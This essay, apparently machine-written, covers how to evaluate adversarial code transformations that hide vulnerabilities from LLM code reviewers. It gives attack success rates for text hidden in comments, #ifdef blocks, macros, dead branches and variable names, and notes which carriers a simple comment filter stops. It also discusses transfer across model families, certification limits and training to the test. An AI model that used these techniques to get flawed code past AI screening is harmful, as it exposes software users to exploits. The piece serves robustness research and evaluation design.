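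A paired test requires the result on each item, which published percentages don't provide. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing the result on every question. A transformation suite should likewise come with the result for every combination of program, model and transformation.

### Do transformations keep their order?

Kendall's rank correlation measures how similar two models' rankings of the transformations by harm are. It equals the number of transformation pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

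Sun and colleagues tested five carriers, which make ten pairs. The success rates on Llama 3.1 8B and StarCoder2-15B rank six pairs in the same order and four in the opposite order, so the correlation between the two models is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. The table gives the correlations for all six target models, calculated from the success rates of text tuned on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | CodeAstra | StarCoder2-15B |
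|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | – | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| CodeAstra | – | – | – | – | 0.6 |

The carriers rank in exactly the same order on Llama and GPT-5-mini, although the attacks succeeded far more often on Llama. The ranking on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the only target from the source family, matches the rankings on Llama and the two OpenAI models about as well as those match one another.

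A rank correlation over only five carriers is a coarse measure, because reversing one pair changes it by 0.2. On GPT-5-mini, the success rates for comments and dead branches differ by less than a percentage point, and swapping their ranks would lower its correlation with Llama from 1 to 0.8. If six models ranked five carriers at random, at least two would produce the same ranking about 12% of the time.

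A single carrier can also determine the result. All four disagreements between Llama and StarCoder2 involve the `#ifdef` block, which was the most effective carrier on Llama and the least effective on StarCoder2. Removing it raises the correlation between the two models from 0.2 to 1.0. A suite with several dozen transformations would give a much more stable correlation.

### Does the suite measure code understanding?

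When an evaluator compares models, the models' ranking matters more than the transformations' ranking. The same statistic can compare how suites tuned on different families rank held-out models. A high correlation means that the ranking depends little on the source family, but the suites could still be measuring something other than understanding.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks using two ideas from the social sciences. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they don't agree too closely with those of tests of different things. A suite meant to test code understanding should therefore rank models in much the same order as a test of output prediction on fixed transformations. It should not mainly reproduce a ranking of models by refusal rate, or by how readily they call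 code vulnerable.

A benchmark's stated purpose is a poor guide to what it measures. AdvBench and HarmBench are both safety benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, but when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, the two landed in different groups. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, so a high HarmBench score partly reflects a general readiness to refuse. A code suite that counts refusals as failures, as *Acoda* does, could measure the same readiness.

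### How many families are enough?

Suppose a suite transfers to all four of the held-out families in a rotation. If the four were random draws from all model families, and the suite failed on 53% of families, four successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, four successes out of four therefore leave open that the suite fails on up to about 53% of families. The general formula for *n* successes out of *n* is

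highest plausible share of failures = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Ten successes out of ten families lower the limit to 26%, and twenty out of twenty lower it to 14%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 successes out of 59.

In the study by Sun and colleagues, the five target models from outside the Qwen family had an average attack success rate of 42%, with a standard deviation between models of about 23 points. If these models are treated as a random sample of families, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from roughly 14% to 70%. The study already used 5,000 functions, and testing a million would barely narrow it.

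*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit for AI agents. It covers leaderboards on which models run inside different scaffolds, the software that gives them tools and carries out their actions. Different scaffolds favour different models, and most benchmarks had tried only two or three scaffolds. The researchers calculated that even infinitely many extra tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

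Model families are not random draws, either. Testers tend to use popular models with public weights, and these often share training data or a teacher. Research on panels of AI judges shows how much such overlap can matter. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to do this less than once. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 was still worth only about two.

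With the same correlation, four held-out families would count as about 1.8 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 53% to about 80%. These figures are an illustration, because errors in judging sentences may be more or less correlated than the effects of code transformations. Correlated errors also make transfer between similar models more likely, but they weaken the inference to families trained on very different data.

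The evidence is mixed on whether a model from a new family adds more information than another model from a family already tested. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of synthetic labels for online shopping, found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between families. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on rough numerical estimates, could not distinguish correlations within families from those between families. A tester can measure both correlations on transformed code before deciding which models to add.

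### Tuning on several models at once

Tuning on several families reduces overfitting to any one of them. In the earlier worked example, a tester picked the best of 100 candidate comments, and the shared and family-specific effects had equal variance. If the tester instead picks the candidate with the highest average failure rate over *k* families, the family-specific effects partly cancel out, and their variance falls to 1/*k* of its original value.

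| Families used for tuning | Failure rate on those families | Failure rate on a held-out family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% |
| 3 | 34% | 31% |
| 10 | 33% | 32% |

Tuning on three families instead of one cuts the gap in failure rate between tuning and held-out families from about 9 points to less than 4. This is mostly because the failure rate on the tuning families falls; the suite becomes only slightly harder for a held-out family. The main benefit is that results on the tuning families better predict results on other families.

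The calculation assumes that the family-specific effects are independent, but three families that share a teacher model could behave more like one. An average can also hide a model on which the tuning failed, as happened with CodeGemma in *Acoda*. Scoring each candidate by its worst result on any source model would prevent that, but a single very robust model could then determine which candidates are selected.

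Tuning on more families leaves fewer for testing. A tester who has five families and tunes on four can test on only one at a time. The tester can rotate which family is held out, but the suites are then tuned on mostly the same models, so their results are not independent.

Processor time is a further limit. Suppose a search on one 32-billion-parameter model takes 20 hours, as it did for Sun and colleagues, and the time grows in proportion to the number of source models. With four families of that size, three used for tuning in each rotation, five carriers and three repeats, the rotations would take 60 searches of 60 hours each. Tuning directly on each family would add 60 searches of 20 hours each. The total is 4,800 hours, or 200 days on one processor. Starting with one carrier would cut the time to 40 days and could show early whether the tuned text beats the untuned control on any held-out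 family.

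## Transformation suites as evaluation standards

A transformation suite can help a tester break a particular system, rank models, or certify that a system meets a minimum level of robustness. Each use needs different evidence, so a suite that is adequate for one can mislead in another.

### Breaking one system

Sceptics of tuned suites are right that a general test must predict failure on models its designers did not use to build it, but a test can be useful without being general. If a company relies on a single AI model to screen its code for vulnerabilities, an attacker only has to fool that model, and it doesn't matter to the company whether the same trick would work on another family. For this purpose a large overfitting gap is harmless, and the best model to tune on is the company's own.

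The attacker can also choose which flaw to hide. GPT-5-mini was the most resistant of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested, and it still detected 56% of the flaws it had originally found, whichever of the five attacks they used. If its answers on different flaws were independent, an attacker who had three such flaws and needed only one to go undetected would succeed about 82% of the time.

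One success is enough, but the tester must check that the rewritten code still contains the flaw and that the model's answer did not change by chance. The test should also cover the whole system, because other parts of it may stop the attack. Sun and colleagues tried a simple filter that removed comments and preprocessor instructions before the model read the code. The filter stopped every attack that hid text in comments, macros or `#ifdef` blocks, but had no effect on attacks that used new variable names or dead branches. They also acknowledge that their tuned names often look unnatural, so a style checker might reject the code.

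A successful attack is evidence about the system that failed. It doesn't show that models from other families would fail, let alone that language models in general cannot understand code. Both claims cover models the tester has not tried, and the sceptic's premise applies fully to them.

### Ranking models

Suppose models A, B and C each fail on 200 of 1,000 transformed programs, so they are equally good. A tester who wants a harder test keeps only the 200 programs on which A failed, so A now scores 0%. B comes from A's family and shares half of A's failures, so it fails on 100 of the 200 and scores 50%. C is unrelated and fails on 40, the number expected by chance, so it scores 80%. A careful tester would leave A out of the ranking because the test is obviously biased against it, but the test is also biased against B, which scores much lower than C only because it resembles A.

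A search for damaging transformations selects in the same way, but from many more candidates. The bias has the same direction but is smaller when the tester applies the winning transformation to new programs, because the source model will get some of them right.

Phang and colleagues found signs of this bias in tests written by hand. ANLI is a set of English-comprehension questions whose writers could see a model's answers as they worked and had an incentive to fool it. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. It later scored markedly below chance on the questions from those rounds, while most other models scored at about chance. Much of its low score is therefore due to how the writers chose the questions.

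A very hard test also ranks models unreliably because their scores are close together. When Phang and colleagues filtered MNLI with their strongest models, the scores were so close that a few questions could change the order. They advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it, and suggest combining several models to filter the questions. That would spread the bias more evenly, but they expect the filtered test to still over-represent questions on which human annotators disagreed.

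Fixed transformations are safer for ranking models because nobody has selected them for their effect on a particular model. It is hard to find ones that still separate good models, which score almost perfectly after renaming, but heavy combinations of transformations separate them better. If a ranking has to use tuned transformations, the tester can leave out the family they were tuned on, rotate which family is held out, or tune on every model with the same search and the same budget. Tuning on every model puts them all at a similar disadvantage if the search works equally well on each.

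### Certifying a minimum level of robustness

A certificate makes a stronger claim than a ranking, because it covers rewrites that nobody has tried. Let *V* be the share of programs for which at least one permitted rewrite would make the system fail. A suite contains only some of the permitted rewrites, so, measurement error aside,

share of programs on which the suite succeeds ≤ *V*.

A failure rate of 10% therefore means that the system is vulnerable on at least 10% of the programs, but it does not set an upper limit on the true figure.

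*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a public ranking of image classifiers, describes the same limitation in terms of bounds. An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose one. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers but often severely understate robustness, so the benchmark reports only upper bounds.

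A suite tuned on other models can give a very loose bound on a model's robustness. For example, CodeAstra would have looked almost immune to renaming if Sun and colleagues had tried only names tuned on Qwen. Testers cannot try every possible name either, because C allows about 200 trillion variable names of exactly eight characters.

A certifier can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. If the certificate covers 24 specified rewrites of each program, the tester can run all 24. The result still depends on which programs the tester chose. If a system passes on all of 300 randomly chosen programs, it could still fail on up to 1% of programs in general, at 95% confidence. But the claim is precise, and a buyer can see what it leaves out. A certifier could reasonably state that the system resists those 24 rewrites, but it would be wrong to shorten this to "robustness".

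### Training to the test

Once a certificate has commercial value, developers have a reason to train on the transformations it covers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on their own attacks, and their results suggest what could happen. The table gives the results for all five attacks, using text tuned again on the fine-tuned model.

| Place of the tuned text | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
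|---|---|---|
| `#ifdef` block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
| Dead branch | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Variable name | 43.5% | 89.6% |

A certificate that covered only comments and `#ifdef` blocks would have missed the 46-point rise for variable names. That rise is far larger than the 11-point spread Sun and colleagues had found between repeated searches on the original model. They trained only one model this way, so the pattern may differ for other models.

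An earlier and broader experiment suggests the same conclusion. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained six small detectors, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on code rewritten with one of 11 fixed transformations. They then tested each detector on code rewritten with the same transformation or a different one. The table shows the average drop in performance relative to ordinary training and unaltered test code, measured in accuracy points for the first dataset and F1 points for the second.

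| Training code | Loss on CodeXGLUE | Loss on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Same transformation as the test | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Different transformation | 3.2 | 5.9 |

Training detectors on the same transformation used in the test recovered most of their performance loss. Risse and Böhme report that training on a different transformation increased the loss by 30.2% on the first dataset and 77.5% on the second. The second figure exaggerates the harm because it averages the six detectors' percentage changes, so a detector whose loss rose from 0.6 to 2.0 points counts as an increase of more than 200%. The average loss on that dataset rose by about 37%, and two of the six detectors did slightly better than before. The safer conclusion is that training on one transformation gave no general protection against others.

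When Risse and Böhme trained detectors on a random mixture of transformations that left out the one used in the test, the detectors regained part of the lost accuracy. The mixture often contained a transformation similar to the missing one, such as another way of adding comments, which may explain some of the improvement.

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) studied changes to the English instructions in programming problems, so their results bear only indirectly on code transformations. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on instructions containing typos, synonyms or rewordings. Such changes reduced the models' scores by 78.2% on average before fine-tuning and by 8.2% afterwards.

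Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions already brought the reduction down to 12.8%, so most of that improvement did not come from the alterations. The remaining difference is also less impressive than it looks. Training on altered instructions raised the average score on altered problems only from 26.3% to 26.8%, while the score on the original problems fell from 30.9% to 29.9%. A lower score on the original problems makes the reduction smaller even if the model does no better on the altered ones.

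The results for the smallest model, StarCoderBase-1B, show how uneven the benefits were. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Fine-tuned on | Original instructions | Typos | Synonyms | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Typos | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Synonyms | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Rewordings | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
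| Mixture | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on typos improved the model's performance on typos but reduced it everywhere else. Training on synonyms made the model worse even on synonyms, although its smaller relative loss (3.5%, compared with 13.6% for the model trained on original instructions) made it look far more robust. Training on the mixture did at least as well as training on original instructions for all three kinds of alteration. The test had only 161 problems, so differences of a point or less mean little.

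A certifier should therefore keep some kinds of transformation out of the published suite and test for them separately. The suite also needs edits that should change the answer, because a model trained to ignore edits might ignore one that fixes a flaw. Risse and Böhme built a dataset of such edits, with 13,100 vulnerable C functions and the repaired version of each. Their six detectors, trained on ordinary data, averaged 65.7% on the usual test and 43.4% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Some of the labels are wrong, since their manual check of 100 supposedly vulnerable functions confirmed a flaw in only 68. Even so, a certifier should not certify a detector for giving stable answers if it can't tell vulnerable code from repaired code.

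### Public, private and refreshed suites

Anyone can check a public suite for broken rewrites and repeat the test. But developers can also train on it, perhaps by accident, since training data often includes public web pages. Honarvar and colleagues raise this concern about security challenges, many of which come from public competitions. Their tool partly addresses the problem by generating new versions of the challenges on demand.

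New versions of a challenge don't entirely remove the problem, because they share the original's underlying exploit. A model that has memorised the original solution might still be able to use it. Testers need new programs as well as new rewrites to rule that out.

A private suite is harder to train on, but outsiders can't check it. That is a serious drawback, because an audit found faults in 23 of 39 published transformations. The suite is also hard to keep private, because testing a closed model usually means sending the code to its developer's servers.

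Hiding a suite's exact text may help less than expected. In the Llama experiment, the trained model resisted comments that Sun and colleagues had tuned after the training, so it had not merely memorised particular strings. A developer who knows that a suite hides text in comments can train on similar examples. At least some kinds of transformation are therefore worth keeping secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the generator, the validity checks and a sample, keep the rest private, and release each edition in full once a new one replaces it.

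Suites also become outdated as models improve. The three easiest challenges used by Honarvar and colleagues are already almost useless for ranking today's models. If newer models fail less often on a suite of tuned text, they may understand code better, or they may just have less in common with the older model the text was tuned on. Tuning new text on the newer models would help to distinguish these explanations.

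Replacing the suite makes scores hard to compare over time, because the new edition may be easier or harder. The tester can run both editions on the same models and keep a core set of transformations the same in both.

### A fixed suite or fresh tuning

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this choice several years ago. They had published many defences against tiny changes to an image's pixels, and had tested each defence with attacks they chose themselves. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs the same search procedure, made up of four attacks, afresh on every model instead of reusing stored images, and the tester has no settings to adjust.

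Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, they found lower robustness than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Some defences had looked strong because the original attack had stalled. In one model, the output scores were so large that almost every entry of the computed gradient was zero, which left the search with no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the model's decisions. A tester who tunes code transformations can also mistake a stuck search for evidence of robustness.

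RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers, but its designers also invite outsiders to test the listed models with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a particular defence. They publish the lowest robustness anyone has found, because AutoAttack alone can overestimate it. One model's paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues ran one of AutoAttack's four searches 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. In response, they added a warning that appears when a search without gradients finds failures that the gradient searches missed.

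Relying only on adaptive attacks had not worked well either. An earlier project, RobustML, collected claims about defences and relied on outsiders to test them, but Croce and colleagues report that too few did. A standard search guarantees every model at least one serious test, and adaptive attacks can then tighten the robustness estimate.

Croce and colleagues also suspected that some attacks had overfitted to the two defended models on which researchers usually tested new attacks. On those models, the best attacks had come to differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. They also found that altered images tuned on robust models transferred poorly to ordinary ones, while transfer in the other direction was strong. If code models behave similarly, a suite tuned on a model trained to resist attacks would make ordinary models look safer than they are.

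Almost six years after RobustBench appeared, *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standard benchmark in its field. One plausible reason is that the search adapts to each new model, which a stored set of altered images could not do. But *VanillaBench* also criticises RobustBench for leaving out ordinary models, so readers can't see how much a defence reduces accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relays complaints that AutoAttack's changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

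The approach is harder to apply to code. Image researchers can limit an attack by how far it may change each pixel, but code has no equally natural measure, so a standard would have to list the permitted rewrites. Three of AutoAttack's four searches need gradients, which testers can't compute for closed models. RobustBench also excludes models whose answers vary randomly, which would rule out GPT-5-mini as Sun and colleagues tested it, because its developer did not let them turn the randomness down. Testers would also have to run a long search for every new model.

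A workable standard for code would test every model with fixed transformations, then with text tuned on several model families, and then with a new search run on that model under a set budget. Each model's score on a program would be its worst result across these tests. Text tuned on other models is worth including because text tuned directly on the target is sometimes less effective. To rank models, testers should run the same kind of search on all of them, even if they have the weights of some. Otherwise a closed model could rank higher merely because the testers couldn't compute its gradients.

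### Official guidance

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks and defences, not a test standard. It describes transfer as a way to attack a model without access to its weights. On adaptive testing, it notes that stronger attacks defeated many published defences, and it cites research that recommends designing new attacks for each defence over reusing familiar ones. That advice favours fresh tuning but does not specify how many model families to cover or how large a gap between them is acceptable.

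The European Union's AI Act is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, to include measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It does not mention transfer between models or adaptive testing. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. A regulator could read "state of the art" as requiring attacks tuned on the model being tested, but the article doesn't explicitly require them. A developer might therefore try to meet the requirement with a public suite tuned on another company's model.

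### What a report of results should state

Image researchers already have a checklist for testing defences. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should use adaptive attacks, use several different kinds, and verify that each search has converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow this advice sometimes overestimated robustness, so readers need enough detail to judge the test for themselves. For a transformation suite, a report should state:

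- whether the result is meant to show that one system fails, to rank models or to support a certificate
- the version and settings of every model, the prompt, the token limit, and any filter or tool that forms part of the system
- the source models, their known relatives among the targets, and the families kept out of all tuning and selection
- the permitted rewrites, the number of attempts per program, and any sign that the search got stuck
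- how the tester checked the rewrites, how many failed, and how the scoring treated those failures
- each model's score on the original programs and its score with untuned text in the same places
- the attack success rate and the number of programs behind it, with false alarms and refusals given separately
- the result of tuning directly on each target, or a plain statement that nobody did so
- the dates of the suite and the models, and whether any developer is known to have trained on these kinds of transformation
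- the uncertainty from the choice of programs, from repeated searches and from the choice of families, with the result for every program available to readers.

In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, five attacks tuned on one Qwen model hid 44% of the flaws that GPT-5-mini had detected. Attacks tuned on GPT-5-mini itself might have hidden more, but the researchers could not run them.
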